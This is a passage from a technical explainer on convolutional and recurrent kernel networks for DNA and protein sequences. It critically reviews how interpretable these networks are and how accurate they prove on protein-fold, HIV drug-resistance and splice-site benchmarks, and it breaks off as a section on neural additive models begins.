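Mairal's solution, developed for images, keeps the kernel but compares each input with a small set of reference points, called anchor points, instead of the whole training set. For DNA, an anchor point is a matrix with four rows and *k* columns, the same shape as a filter, and the layer compares it with every *k*-letter piece of the sequence.

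The comparison has to change smoothly as the anchor changes, or gradient descent has nothing to follow. Exact word matching does not, because it jumps from 0 to 1. A Gaussian kernel does. With one-hot letters and anchor columns of length 1 it can be written as

$$K(z,x)=\exp\big(\alpha(\langle z,x\rangle-k)\big)$$

where *x* is now a piece of *k* letters. If the anchor is itself an exact word that differs from *x* in *m* letters, this equals *e*<sup>−α*m*</sup>. At α = 1, one mismatch gives 0.37 and two give 0.14. *Convolutional Kitchen Sinks for Transcription Factor Binding Site Prediction* (2017) shows how this connects to the string kernels. A very sharp Gaussian reproduces the spectrum kernel, and a softer one behaves like the mismatch kernel.

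A convolutional filter computes the inner product ⟨*z*,*x*⟩ at each position as it slides along the sequence, so up to this point the unit is a filter followed by an exponential activation. Koo and Ploenzke's filters matched motifs more often with this activation.

A further step separates a kernel layer from a filter bank. In feature space, each anchor is a point, and the anchors together span a flat subspace. The Nyström method replaces Φ(*x*) with its projection, the nearest point in that subspace. Write *K*<sub>Z</sub>(*x*) for the list of similarities between *x* and the *q* anchors, and *K*<sub>ZZ</sub> for the *q* × *q* matrix of similarities among the anchors. The projection is a weighted sum of the anchors, and the least-squares weights are *K*<sub>ZZ</sub><sup>−1</sup>*K*<sub>Z</sub>(*x*). The inner product of two projections is then

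$$K_Z(x)^\top K_{ZZ}^{-1}\,K_Z(x')$$

Splitting the inverse evenly between the two sides gives each input its own list of *q* numbers:

$$\psi(x)=K_{ZZ}^{-1/2}\,K_Z(x)$$

The ordinary inner product of ψ(*x*) and ψ(*x*′) now approximates the kernel. A layer with 128 anchors has to compare each piece of sequence with each of them and compute the inverse square root of a 128 × 128 matrix, however many training examples there are.

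Mairal starts the anchors at the centres of clusters of randomly sampled pieces. Since ψ is a smooth function of the anchors, backpropagation can then adjust them together with the final layer's weights. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network had an error rate of about 10%, which was competitive but not the best at the time.

*Convolutional Kitchen Sinks* instead approximates the same kernel's feature map with random projections. This also avoids the large matrix, but a random direction need not resemble a motif, so the choice of approximation matters for anyone who wants to interpret the units.

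### When anchors resemble each other

The matrix *K*<sub>ZZ</sub><sup>−1/2</sup> multiplies the anchor similarities before the network uses them. To see what it does, take two anchors whose similarity to each other is *c*. Then

$$K_{ZZ}=\begin{pmatrix}1&c\\c&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and its inverse square root has

$$\tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1+c}}+\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-c}}\right)\ \text{on the diagonal and}\ \ \tfrac12\left(\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1+c}}-\tfrac{1}{\sqrt{1-c}}\right)\ \text{off it.}$$

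| Similarity of the anchors | Diagonal | Off-diagonal | Outputs for a piece identical to anchor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *c* = 0.1 | 1.004 | −0.05 | 1.00 and 0.05 |
| *c* = 0.6 | 1.19 | −0.40 | 0.95 and 0.32 |

At *c* = 0.1, each output is almost exactly the similarity to one anchor, so a person can read the unit as that anchor's motif. At *c* = 0.6, the second output is 1.19 times the similarity to anchor 2 minus 0.40 times the similarity to anchor 1. It is negative when a piece is more than three times as similar to anchor 1 as to anchor 2. The second unit therefore responds to a contrast between two motifs, and a logo of anchor 2 alone would be misleading.

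Because of this mixing, an anchor can affect the prediction even when the final layer gives the corresponding output a weight of 0. Suppose output 1 has a weight of 0 and output 2 has a weight of 1. Multiplying these weights by *K*<sub>ZZ</sub><sup>−1/2</sup> gives the weights on the anchor similarities themselves, which are −0.40 and 1.19 at *c* = 0.6. If two pieces are equally similar to anchor 2, the one closer to anchor 1 therefore gets the lower prediction.

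This correction is exact if the network sums or averages the outputs over the sequence and then applies a linear layer. It fails if the network takes the maximum of each mixed output over all positions, because mixing before taking the maximum gives a different result from mixing afterward.

Anchors could plausibly be very similar to one another. At α = 0.5, two anchors that are exact words have a similarity of 0.61 if they differ in one letter and 0.08 if they differ in five. If a kernel layer learned several variants of the same stretch, as Basset did with CTCF, the outputs for those variants would be mixtures.

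The number of anchors matters as well. If 128 anchors all have a similarity of 0.1 to one another, each output is 1.05 times the input's similarity to its own anchor, minus 0.006 times its similarity to each of the other 127. Those 127 small weights add up to 0.78 and mostly cancel the response to sequence that resembles every anchor a little. A piece identical to one anchor still gives 0.97 on that anchor's unit and 0.02 on each of the others. Many weak similarities between anchors therefore make a unit much less difficult to interpret than one strong similarity does.

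### Kernel networks for DNA and proteins

*Biological Sequence Modeling with Convolutional Kernel Networks* (Chen, Jacob and Mairal, 2019) brought this design to biology as CKN-seq. Its kernel is a smooth version of the mismatch kernel and compares all the *k*-letter pieces of two sequences. Each column of a learned anchor can mix letters, so a single anchor can cover a site that reads either TGT or TAT, while the spectrum kernel needs a separate word for each.

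CKN-seq can learn its anchors in two ways. In the unsupervised version, clustering chooses the anchors without using the labels, and training sets only the final weights. This worked best on small datasets but needed many more anchors, which leaves more units to interpret. In the supervised version, training also adjusts the anchors, and only a few are needed. Chen and colleagues also combined the two. They tested CKN-seq on transcription factor binding and on detecting distantly related proteins, and report that it predicted better than DeepBind, an early CNN for protein binding, especially when training data was scarce.

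Chen and colleagues interpret the network by converting what it has learned into sequence logos. On simulated data with known motifs, these logos were more informative than DeepBind's and matched the motifs more closely.

CKN-seq handles insertions and deletions poorly, although they are common in evolution. An extra letter in the middle of a motif shifts every later letter out of line with the anchor. Chen, Jacob and Mairal (2019), in *Recurrent Kernel Networks*, therefore compare subsequences that may skip letters, and multiply a match by a penalty λ (between 0 and 1) for each letter skipped. For example, GATTA contains GAT once without a gap (weight 1) and once as GA-T, with one letter skipped (weight λ). Setting λ to 0 recovers the kernel of CKN-seq, apart from a detail of normalisation.

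A protein of 300 amino acids has about 1.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> subsequences of ten letters, too many to list, but the layer can compute the sum in one pass over the sequence. For each anchor and each column *j*, it keeps a running total of the weighted matches so far to the anchor's first *j* columns. At each new letter, it shrinks the total for column *j* by a factor of λ and adds the previous total for column *j* − 1 times the similarity between the new letter and column *j*. This takes about 3,000 updates per anchor for the same protein. The layer is recurrent because it carries these totals along the sequence, so the model is called a recurrent kernel network (RKN).

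Chen and colleagues tested both designs on recognising protein folds, the overall three-dimensional shapes of proteins. The first benchmark had 85 tasks, typically with around 9,000 training proteins each. They scored methods by AUROC and AUROC50, which covers the curve only up to the first 50 false positives. Some methods encoded amino acids as one-hot vectors and others with BLOSUM62, a table of how readily one amino acid replaces another in evolution. The kernel networks had 128 anchors, each ten amino acids long, and the rows below are for the versions that take the maximum over the sequence.

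| Method | One-hot: AUROC | One-hot: AUROC50 | BLOSUM62: AUROC | BLOSUM62: AUROC50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM with mismatch kernel | 0.814 | 0.467 | – | – |
| SVM with local alignment kernel | – | – | 0.834 | 0.504 |
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | 0.830 | 0.566 | – | – |
| CKN-seq | 0.837 | 0.572 | 0.866 | 0.621 |
| RKN | 0.844 | 0.587 | 0.871 | 0.629 |

With the same one-hot input, the kernel networks have only a small advantage over the LSTM. Much of their lead comes from BLOSUM62, which the LSTM did not use. Allowing gaps raised RKN's AUROC50 with BLOSUM62 only slightly, from 0.618 with λ fixed at 0 to 0.629 with λ tuned. Averaging over the sequence instead of taking the maximum lowered RKN's AUROC50 to 0.571. Chen and colleagues take the maximum over the mixed outputs, so a person cannot exactly undo the mixing in the more accurate version.

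Their second benchmark includes a direct comparison with DeepSF, a CNN. The networks were trained on 14,699 proteins, then assigned each of 2,533 test proteins to one of 1,195 folds.

| Method | Parameters | Correct on first guess | Correct within five guesses | First guess, hardest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSF (CNN) | 920,000 | 73.0% | 90.3% | 51.4% |
| CKN, 128 anchors | 211,000 | 76.3% | 92.2% | 43.8% |
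| CKN, 512 anchors | 843,000 | 84.1% | 94.3% | 45.4% |
| RKN, 128 anchors | 211,000 | 77.8% | 92.9% | 60.5% |
| RKN, 512 anchors | 843,000 | 85.3% | 95.0% | 71.4% |

The kernel networks beat the CNN overall with less than a quarter of its parameters. PSI-BLAST, a standard program that searches for similar known sequences, got 84.5% right on its first guess, but only 18.9% in the hardest group, where the test protein shares a fold with training proteins but is not closely related to them. RKN's lead there suggests that allowing gaps in motifs helps with distant relatives. However, the group probably contains only 37 proteins, since DeepSF's scores correspond to 19, 25 and 27 correct answers out of 37. RKN's lead of 26 percentage points over CKN is therefore about ten proteins.

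Neither benchmark shows that a network with readable units is as accurate as one without them. BLOSUM62 replaces each letter with a list of substitution scores, so an anchor no longer has one row per letter. In the second benchmark, the input at each position had 45 numbers, including predictions of the protein's local structure and an evolutionary profile as well as the letter, so an anchor learned from them describes more than a sequence motif. The accuracy figures show that kernel layers can compete with the CNNs and recurrent networks of their time on several thousand training proteins, but Chen and colleagues did not measure how readable the anchors were in the same experiments.

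Researchers also disagree about whether these networks are interpretable. Chen and colleagues describe the anchors as motifs, while Ditz, Reuter and Pfeifer (2021) argue in *Convolutional Motif Kernel Networks* that both CKN-seq and RKN still needed post-hoc interpretation. Both views are reasonable. An anchor is a single object that resembles a motif, so it is easier to interpret than an SVM with a million word weights. But its output may be a mixture, and its logo, like an ordinary filter's, does not show how much the motif contributed to a given prediction.

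Both kernels also score a motif the same wherever it lies in the sequence. RKN accounts for spacing inside a motif, but neither kernel can represent a pattern that matters only at position 88, which is the kind of information virologists need about HIV. The oligo kernel can represent position, but it matches only exact words. Ditz and colleagues therefore combined its approximate matching of position with learned motifs in a new kernel, the position-aware motif kernel.

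## How does a motif kernel network tie units to motifs and positions?

Ditz and colleagues built this kernel into the convolutional motif kernel network (CMKN). Each anchor in its kernel layer pairs a motif with a position in the sequence. A piece of sequence scores highly against an anchor when its letters are similar to the motif and it lies near that position. On HIV drug resistance, CMKN predicted about as well as the best older methods, and most of the positions it relied on were ones virologists had already linked to resistance. But every "motif" in those experiments was a single amino acid, which makes the network equivalent to a table of weights, one for each amino acid at each position. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about how much accuracy is lost by using readable motifs.

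### Letters and position in one score

The kernel multiplies two similarities, one for position and one for letters. The oligo kernel compares positions by their squared distance, but a convolutional layer computes inner products, so Ditz and colleagues place the positions on half a circle. Position *p* in a sequence of length *L* becomes the point

$$\tilde p=\left(\cos\frac{\pi p}{L},\ \sin\frac{\pi p}{L}\right)$$

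The inner product of two such points is the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 when the positions are equal and falls as they move apart. On a full circle the last position would sit beside the first, which is presumably why they use only half. The similarity of positions *p* and *q* is then

$$K_{\text{position}}(p,q)=\exp\left(\frac{\beta}{2\sigma^2}\left(\langle\tilde p,\tilde q\rangle-1\right)\right)$$

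As in the oligo kernel, σ is the tolerance. β corrects for an effect of the half circle, on which neighbouring positions get closer together as the sequence gets longer. They are 0.031 apart in a sequence of 100 letters and 0.003 apart in one of 1,000. Ditz and colleagues found by trial that β = *L*²/10 makes the curve match the oligo kernel's, and they checked this for lengths from 10 to a million. For small distances the cosine is about 1 − π²(*p* − *q*)²/(2*L*²). Putting this into the formula gives exactly the oligo kernel when β = *L*²/π², which is close to *L*²/10 because π² is about 9.87.

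Letter similarity is the same Gaussian comparison that CKN-seq uses, exp(α(⟨ω,ω′⟩ − *k*)), where ω and ω′ are tables with one column for each of the motif's *k* places. Each column is scaled so that the squares of its entries add up to 1. A larger α makes the similarity drop faster as the letters diverge.

As in CKN-seq, a column can mix letters, so one anchor can match several letters at a position and weight them differently. Suppose a motif has G at one position in two thirds of its occurrences and T in the other third. After scaling, the column's entries are 0.89 for G and 0.45 for T. With α = 1, the similarity is multiplied by 0.90 for a sequence with G at that position, 0.58 for one with T, and 0.37 for one with A or C.

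The full score is the product of the two factors. The table shows this score for a five-letter motif in a sequence of 100 letters, with β = 1000, σ = 4 and α = 1, the settings used in an experiment described below.

| Distance from the anchor's position | All letters match | One letter wrong | Two letters wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
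| 20 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 |

At these settings, shifting the motif by five positions lowers the score less than changing one letter. For comparison, a random five-letter sequence at exactly the right position scores 0.04 on average.

To compare two whole sequences, the kernel adds up this product over every pair of pieces, one from each sequence. Ditz and colleagues derive the sum from motif functions. A sequence's motif function is defined over all possible motifs and positions, and each piece of the sequence adds a smooth bump centred on its own letters and position. The kernel measures how much the bumps of two sequences overlap, much as the oligo kernel does for exact words. An SVM could use the kernel directly, but each comparison of two 100-letter sequences would take about 10,000 products, and CMKN instead compares pieces only with anchors.

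### From anchors to a prediction

Ditz and colleagues set up and train the kernel layer as Mairal does, except that they start the anchors from clusters of letter-and-position pairs. The layer outputs one number per anchor at each position of the input. HIV's protease has 99 letters, and the model for the drug indinavir uses 75 anchors, so the layer has 7,425 outputs. A fully connected layer reduces these to 200 numbers, and another reduces those to two scores, one for "resistant" and one for "susceptible".

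The fully connected layers have no activation function, which is essential for interpreting the network. Suppose two mutations each add 1 to an intermediate number with a bias of −1, and a ReLU follows. Either mutation alone gives 0, but both together give 1, so the effect of each depends on whether the other is present. Without the ReLU, each mutation adds the same amount regardless of the rest of the sequence. The two layers are then equivalent to a single layer, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

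CMKN's score for a class is therefore a constant plus one term for each position, and each term depends only on the *k* letters starting there. When *k* is 1, each term depends on a single letter, so the trained network is equivalent to a table with a row for each of the 20 amino acids and a column for each position, which makes 1,980 entries for protease. Such a network cannot represent a mutation that matters only when another is present.

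The position factor also has less effect than its formula suggests, because the fully connected layer has separate weights for each input position. An anchor at position 20 and an input piece at position 40 have the same position similarity in every sequence, so a larger weight on the anchor's output at position 40 can compensate for a low similarity. But a weight is unlikely to grow 400-fold to offset a factor of 0.003, so a small σ still pushes each anchor towards matching pieces near its own position. With a large σ, the network learns motif positions mostly through the separate weights.

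The tolerances that Ditz and colleagues' search selected for HIV fit this account. For 10 of the 17 drugs the best σ was 16, the largest value they tried. An SVM with the oligo kernel, for which σ is the only control on position, did best with σ = 1 for 13 of the 17. At σ = 16 in protease, an anchor for asparagine at position 88 responds more strongly to asparagine 30 places away (0.45) than to a different amino acid at position 88 (0.37), so the anchor's position only loosely indicates where its motif occurs.

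### Reading importance from the weights

To find how important a position is for a class in a trained CMKN, Ditz and colleagues average the positive weights connecting that position's outputs to the class. To find the motif for that class at that position, they average the anchors that have positive connections, weighted by those same connection weights. Sorting each column of the averaged table then ranks the letters at that place in the motif.

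This recipe is only an approximation, even though the exact answer is available. As written, the formula assigns 1 to any intermediate number that feeds only the class in question, however large or small its weight. It ignores paths with a negative weight, although two negative weights in a row have a positive effect. The invented example below has three kernel-layer outputs, each with one path to the resistant class.

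| Output | Weight to the intermediate number | Weight from there to "resistant" | Actual effect | Effect counted by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2 |
| V | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| W | −1 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The formula ranks U above V, although V has fifteen times U's effect, and it misses W. Multiplying the weights of the two layers would give the correct numbers with no extra computation.

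The recipe also treats each output as the response of one anchor, but the Nyström projection mixes the responses of different anchors in each output. At σ = 16, two protease anchors for the same amino acid ten places apart have a similarity of 0.91, which is easily high enough for the mixing to matter. For networks with *k* = 1, it is safer to skip the anchors, feed in each amino acid at each position, and record how the score changes. The resulting table of 1,980 entries describes the whole model and doesn't depend on how anyone interprets an anchor.

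### A test with planted motifs

To check that the recipe finds real patterns, Ditz and colleagues generated 1,000 random DNA sequences of 100 letters and planted a five-letter motif in each. In half of them, the negative class, the motif was within five places of position 20, and in the other half a different motif was within five places of position 80. Copies of each motif varied. For instance, a third of the negative motif's copies had T in second place and the rest had G. CMKN had 50 anchors and trained for 50 epochs (passes through the data).

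The averaged motifs at positions 20 and 80 closely resembled the planted ones, and the importance scores for the right classes peaked around those two positions. Since σ was 4, an anchor at position 20 gives at least 0.68 of its full response to any copy of the motif within five places, if the letters match.

The planted-motif experiment is an easy test. Each class had one motif, in its own part of the sequence, and Ditz and colleagues set the motif length to the true length of five. Koo and Eddy's test was much harder, with 12 motifs that could lie anywhere in the sequence. Ditz and colleagues present their result as a picture, without counting successes over repeated runs or comparing against another method. The experiment does show that the recipe can recover a motif and its location from labels alone when both are simple, despite the approximations in the formula.

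### Predicting HIV drug resistance

The main experiment used Stanford University's HIV drug resistance database, which records how much more of a drug is needed to suppress a given viral strain than the ordinary virus. Ditz and colleagues used these measurements to class strains as susceptible or resistant to drugs from three groups. Protease inhibitors block the enzyme that cuts the virus's proteins to size. The other two groups block reverse transcriptase, the enzyme that copies the virus's RNA into DNA. Nucleoside inhibitors (NRTIs) imitate the building blocks of DNA, while non-nucleoside inhibitors (NNRTIs) attach to the enzyme.

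The data are scarce, with between 183 and 793 strains for each of 17 drugs. Rilpivirine, which had only 83 strains, was excluded. They trained a separate network for each drug and evaluated it by five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set for a model trained on the rest. The table gives the mean Matthews correlation (MCC) for each drug group, with the standard deviation over drugs and folds.

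| Model | Protease inhibitors | NRTIs | NNRTIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMKN | 0.81 ± 0.10 | 0.76 ± 0.11 | 0.81 ± 0.08 |
| Same network with an ordinary convolution | 0.77 ± 0.11 | 0.74 ± 0.12 | 0.78 ± 0.10 |
| SVM with oligo kernel | 0.81 ± 0.09 | 0.75 ± 0.10 | 0.79 ± 0.12 |
| Random forest | 0.79 ± 0.13 | 0.74 ± 0.15 | 0.75 ± 0.12 |
| SVM with polynomial kernel | 0.75 ± 0.10 | 0.70 ± 0.12 | 0.63 ± 0.14 |
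| CKN-seq | 0.60 ± 0.11 | 0.54 ± 0.13 | 0.42 ± 0.15 |

The random forest combines the votes of 500 decision trees. CMKN has the highest MCC, or ties for it, in every drug group. Its AUROC is slightly lower than those of the random forest and the oligo-kernel SVM on protease inhibitors (0.96 against 0.97) and NRTIs (0.93 against 0.94).

Apart from CKN-seq and the polynomial SVM, the models are within 0.06 of one another, and the standard deviations are around 0.1. That doesn't prove they are equal, because much of the spread comes from some drugs being harder than others for every model. CMKN, for example, scored 0.88 for lamivudine and 0.61 for tenofovir. Ditz and colleagues used the same folds for all models, so comparing the models fold by fold would remove this shared variation, but they report only the separate averages.

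The small samples also add noise. Only about 33 of the 273 strains tested against darunavir (12%) were resistant, which leaves six or seven in each fold. CMKN's accuracy for this drug was 94.5%, compared with 87.9% for calling every strain susceptible, and its MCC varied by 0.13 between folds.

The scores are also somewhat too high. For each drug, Ditz and colleagues tried up to 15 combinations of σ and anchor number and reported the best one's results on the same five folds they used to choose it, with no separate test set, so some of its advantage is luck. The two SVMs benefited in the same way, with 35 combinations each. The random forest did not, because it ran with standard settings. The network with an ordinary convolution used CMKN's settings, so it apparently did not benefit either. This selection effect alone could explain a difference of 0.03 between CMKN and that network.

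Ditz and colleagues also put the random forest and the polynomial SVM at a disadvantage by encoding each amino acid as an integer, its place in the alphabet, which misrepresents which amino acids are alike. A tree can work around this with several splits, but a polynomial can do so much less easily. This may be part of why the polynomial SVM trails the oligo-kernel SVM by 0.16 on NNRTIs.

### What the ablation compares

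The row for the ordinary convolution reports an ablation, a test that changes one part of a model to see what that part contributes. It appears to be the fairest comparison in the table, because only the kernel layer differs. For NNRTIs, the model scored 0.81 with the kernel layer and 0.78 with the convolution.

However, Ditz and colleagues fixed the motif length at 1 for all the HIV models, reasoning that longer motifs would offer no advantage because single amino-acid changes cause resistance. This is sensible biology, but it changes what the ablation can test. A filter of length 1, like an anchor of length 1, responds to a single amino acid. If linear layers follow the filters, that network is also equivalent to a table of amino acids by positions. The two networks can therefore represent exactly the same set of predictions and are equally easy to read. Since neither is less constrained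 than the other, the 0.03 difference between them can only come from training.

The oligo-kernel SVM, which also uses words of length 1, is nearly the same kind of model, since it adds up a weight for each letter at each position. The three models score within 0.04 of each other in every drug group, as one would expect from their similar form.

The random forest and the polynomial SVM can represent combinations of mutations, and neither did better. This is only weak evidence that combinations add little to prediction here, because both models used the crude integer encoding and had only a few hundred strains to learn from. A fair test would need a flexible network that works well on this task, and the table has none. Ditz and colleagues tried a CNN that another group had published for HIV resistance, which had two layers of nine-letter filters with pooling in between. The published script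 failed, so they rebuilt the network. Their version reached a mean MCC of 0.1, hardly better than guessing, so it may well not have trained properly. They left it out of the main comparison.

The big gap in the table is between CMKN and CKN-seq, which score 0.81 and 0.42 for NNRTIs. CKN-seq scores a motif the same wherever it lies, so it is nearly useless for telling which amino acid occupies a particular position. The comparison shows that position matters for resistance, but not that the position-aware kernel is the best way to represent it, since an ordinary convolution with separate weights for each position closes nearly all of the gap.

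### Which positions the networks rely on

To see what the networks had learned, Ditz and colleagues computed the importance of every position and averaged it over the networks for each drug group. They then subtracted the average over the 11 positions around each position and kept the ten highest peaks per group. Known resistance positions made up nine of the ten peaks for protease inhibitors, eight for NRTIs and seven for NNRTIs.

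The strength of this result depends on how many positions are on the list of known ones. If a third of all positions were on it, ten picked at random would include three or four, so seven would be clearly but not dramatically better than chance. Subtracting the local average also changes the ranking, because important positions close together raise the average and lower each other's rank.

The amino acids in the motifs also mostly matched known biology. In the motifs for resistance, the top amino acids were known resistance mutations. In the motifs for susceptibility, they were the ordinary virus's amino acids or harmless variants, with a few exceptions that Ditz and colleagues trace to averaging over drugs. One is leucine at position 50 of protease, which makes the virus highly resistant to atazanavir but more susceptible to every other drug in the group. Valine at position 184 of reverse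 transcriptase likewise protects the virus against lamivudine but makes it more sensitive to zidovudine, stavudine and tenofovir. An average over the group can't represent these opposite effects, although the separate networks for each drug could.

In the supplement, Ditz and colleagues compare CMKN with post-hoc explanation. For each method, they calculated what share of the known resistance positions was among its 20 most important positions. CMKN did about as well as the random forest and a CNN, both explained with standard post-hoc methods, and all three did significantly better than the oligo-kernel SVM. They argue that CMKN is still more useful because the post-hoc methods gave only positions, while CMKN also gave the amino acids.

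But the CNN in this comparison was the rebuilt one, which had an MCC of 0.1 and could hardly predict resistance. It still found the known positions about as well as CMKN did, while the oligo-kernel SVM, which predicts resistance about as well as CMKN, found fewer. So how well a model finds the known positions is not closely tied to how well it uses them. One possible reason is that known resistance positions tend to vary between strains, so a method that picks out variable positions would score well even if it had learned little about resistance.

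### Explaining a single strain

For an individual strain, Ditz and colleagues take the ten most important positions for the drug. At each position, they compare the strain's sequence with the learned resistance and susceptibility motifs and mark the position by the motif that overlaps more with the sequence. They show the result for nelfinavir, a protease inhibitor, and three randomly chosen strains.

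| True class | Predicted class | Positions marked as resistant | Marks they confirm from known mutations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susceptible | Susceptible | 63, 88 | None |
| Resistant | Resistant | 63, 71, 88, 90 | 90 |
| Resistant | Susceptible | 10, 84, 88 | 10, 84 |

All three strains carry the false mark for asparagine at position 88, an error that Ditz and colleagues call apparently systematic. They also found no experimental support for marking position 63. Of the nine marks, they confirm three, reject three, doubt two and do not discuss the one at position 71.

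The error plausibly persists because the model is additive. If nearly every strain has asparagine at position 88, its weight adds nearly the same amount to every score, and the constant term can cancel it. Correcting the weight would then hardly change any prediction, so training does little to correct it. The same would happen at any position where one amino acid is almost universal. To a person reading the explanation, however, the wrong mark looks as important as a correct one.

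Ditz and colleagues see the third strain as the best case for their method. The network wrongly predicted that nelfinavir would work, but a virologist would recognise the marked mutations at positions 10 and 84 as warning signs. A virologist who also knew to ignore 63 and 88 would correctly see no warning signs in the first strain and two in each of the others. But the virologist needs to know the mutations already, and could have found the two in the third strain by checking its sequence against a published list.

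The display also does not explain the wrong prediction. The size of each mark measures how well the strain matches a motif, not how much the position added to the score, so the marks do not add up to the prediction. Listing the strain's terms from the 1,980-entry table would show which others outweighed positions 10 and 84. There is no evidence yet on whether such displays help anyone. Ditz and colleagues note that judging them would take a study with medical practitioners, which they leave for later.

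### Splice sites

The splice-site experiments come closer to testing real motifs because Ditz and colleagues let the motif length vary from two to five letters. They chose the settings by cross-validation on the training data alone, then scored the network once on a separate test set, which avoids the optimistic bias in the HIV results. They used two benchmarks of human splice sites, NN269 and DGSplicer, each with separate tests for donor sites, where introns begin, and acceptor sites, where they end.

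Most of the competing scores come from Sonnenburg and colleagues, and those for SpliceRover, an ordinary CNN, come from its own publication. Each cell of the table gives AUROC, then AUPRC.

| Test | CMKN | Markov chain | SVM, weighted degree kernel | SVM, weighted degree with shifts | SpliceRover (CNN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NN269 acceptor | 0.97, 0.94 | 0.97, 0.88 | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.99, 0.94 | 0.99, – |
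| NN269 donor | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.98, 0.92 | 0.99, 0.93 | 0.98, 0.93 | 0.98, – |
| DGSplicer acceptor | 0.97, 0.65 | 0.97, 0.31 | 0.98, 0.32 | 0.97, 0.29 | – |
| DGSplicer donor | 0.98, 0.65 | 0.98, 0.42 | 0.98, 0.40 | 0.97, 0.36 | – |

NN269 is a poor dataset for telling these methods apart. Each of its test sets has about 1,000 sequences, of which about 200 are real sites, and *Effective Automated Feature Construction and Selection for Classification of Biological Sequences* found no statistically significant difference among the methods it compared on NN269. A plain PWM reached an AUPRC of 0.91 on the acceptor sites and 0.92 on the donor sites. CMKN's AUROC was 0.02 lower than SpliceRover's on acceptors and the same on donors. SpliceRover is the only conventional neural network in the table.

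On the DGSplicer data, CMKN's AUROC is no better than that of the older methods, but its AUPRC is one and a half to two times as high. A higher share of real sites in the test sets would raise the AUPRC, but it doesn't explain the difference, because Ditz and colleagues removed decoys only from the training data, leaving four for each real site. The test sets have 80,539 acceptor and 57,067 donor sequences, of which 0.6% and 0.8% are real, the same as in Sonnenburg and colleagues' experiments.

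The result is surprising but possible, because a model can improve the top of its ranking a great deal without changing its AUROC much. CMKN's score is a sum of terms for the short piece at each position, which is close in form to the SVM with the weighted degree kernel, so there is no obvious reason why it should put so many more real sites at the top. CMKN also learned from far less data. Using four decoys for each real site cut its acceptor training set from about 322,000 sequences to about 9,500, while Sonnenburg and colleagues report that their own models kept improving as they added training sequences.

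The gap might come from how the AUPRC was computed. CMKN has an output for each class, and some software reports the average of the two classes' AUPRCs. Decoys make up 99.4% of the test set, so their AUPRC would be almost exactly 1.00. An AUPRC of 0.30 for real acceptor sites would then be reported as 0.65. Averaging would not change the AUROC, which is the same whichever of the two classes counts as positive. The NN269 scores also fit this explanation. An AUPRC of 0.89 for real acceptors and 0.99 for decoys would average 0.94, and 0.89 is about what the Markov chain and the PWM achieve. If CMKN's AUPRCs are such averages, it would be roughly level with the older methods on every test, as its AUROC suggests.

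This is a conjecture, and Ditz and colleagues state only that they used the area under the precision-recall curve. Rerunning the benchmark with the experiment scripts in the public code repository, *CMKN* by jditz, could settle the matter. Until then, the scores of 0.65 are weak evidence that CMKN outperforms the older methods, and they are its only large advantage over a method that can also represent position.

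Even if the scores are right, the benchmark is narrow, with acceptor sequences of 36 letters and donor sequences of 18. When Sonnenburg and colleagues cut the acceptor sequences to 18 letters, the AUPRC of both their Markov chain and their SVM fell by about 60%, and they found useful signals as far as 80 letters from a splice site. They concluded that the sequences in both benchmarks are too short for the best discrimination. They also warn that the choice of decoys can greatly affect measured performance.

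The splice-site motifs that Ditz and colleagues display are convincing because they match well-known features. For donor sites, the network learned the letters AG just before the intron. For acceptor sites, it learned the run of C and T that precedes the end of the intron and a G just after it. GT and AG, the letter pairs at the splice sites themselves, came out less clearly, as they should, because every decoy has them too and they can't help distinguish the classes.

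Those motifs come from different networks than the ones that produced the scores. To display motifs, Ditz and colleagues retrained CMKN on NN269 with motifs of 8 letters for donors and 17 for acceptors. Their search for the most accurate settings had tried motifs of at most five letters, and had chosen two for NN269 acceptors. They do not report how well the networks with longer motifs predict. Without scores for both networks on the same test set, a reader cannot tell whether the longer motifs reduce accuracy.

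A CMKN layer also has only one motif length, although real motifs vary in length. Ditz and colleagues suggest combining layers with different lengths. They also want to extend the design to several layers while keeping it readable, which is harder because a second kernel layer would let the effect of one motif depend on another. A conference poster by Ditz (2022) lists tuberculosis among the next applications. Ditz, Reuter and Pfeifer (2023), in *COmic*, have since applied kernel networks to omics data, which are measurements of many genes or other molecules at once and contain no sequence motifs.

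## Can a prediction be written as a sum of motif contributions?

A trained CMKN computes a sum with one term for each position in the sequence. This suits HIV's protease, where position 88 is the same place in every strain, but not an enhancer. A transcription factor's site can lie almost anywhere in an enhancer, and a biologist wants to know what the site contributes wherever it is. Additive networks therefore give each motif its own small network and add up the outputs.

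The main example for DNA is ExplaiNN. It predicted protein binding and chromatin accessibility almost as well as more complex networks, but fell further behind on fly enhancers, where combinations of different motifs probably matter. Its sum is exact, but the individual terms are harder to interpret than their sequence logos suggest.

### Neural additive models

A generalised additive model predicts an outcome *y* from features *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>K</sub> by adding up one curve per feature:

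$$g(\mathbb{E}[y])=\beta+\sum_{j=1}^{K}f_j(x_j)$$

Here β is a constant, *f*<sub>j</sub> is the curve for feature *j*, and *g* is a fixed function chosen to suit the type of outcome. For yes-or-no outcomes, *g* is usually the log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Statisticians traditionally fitted the curves with smooth polynomial pieces. *Neural Additive Models* (Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues, 2020) instead used a small neural network for each curve and trained all the networks together. In a model of house prices, one network receives only the median income of the area and another only its longitude.

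Agarwal and colleagues emphasise that plots of each network's output against its input describe exactly how the model computes a prediction, so a person could work out any prediction by reading values off the curves and adding them. They shift each curve to average zero over the training data. A contribution of zero then means that the feature has its average effect.

The models were tested on predicting deaths in intensive care (MIMIC-II), credit card fraud, Californian house prices and credit scores (FICO). The comparison models included XGBoost, which combines many decision trees.

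| Model | MIMIC-II (AUC, higher is better) | Card fraud (AUC) | House prices (error, lower is better) | FICO (error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
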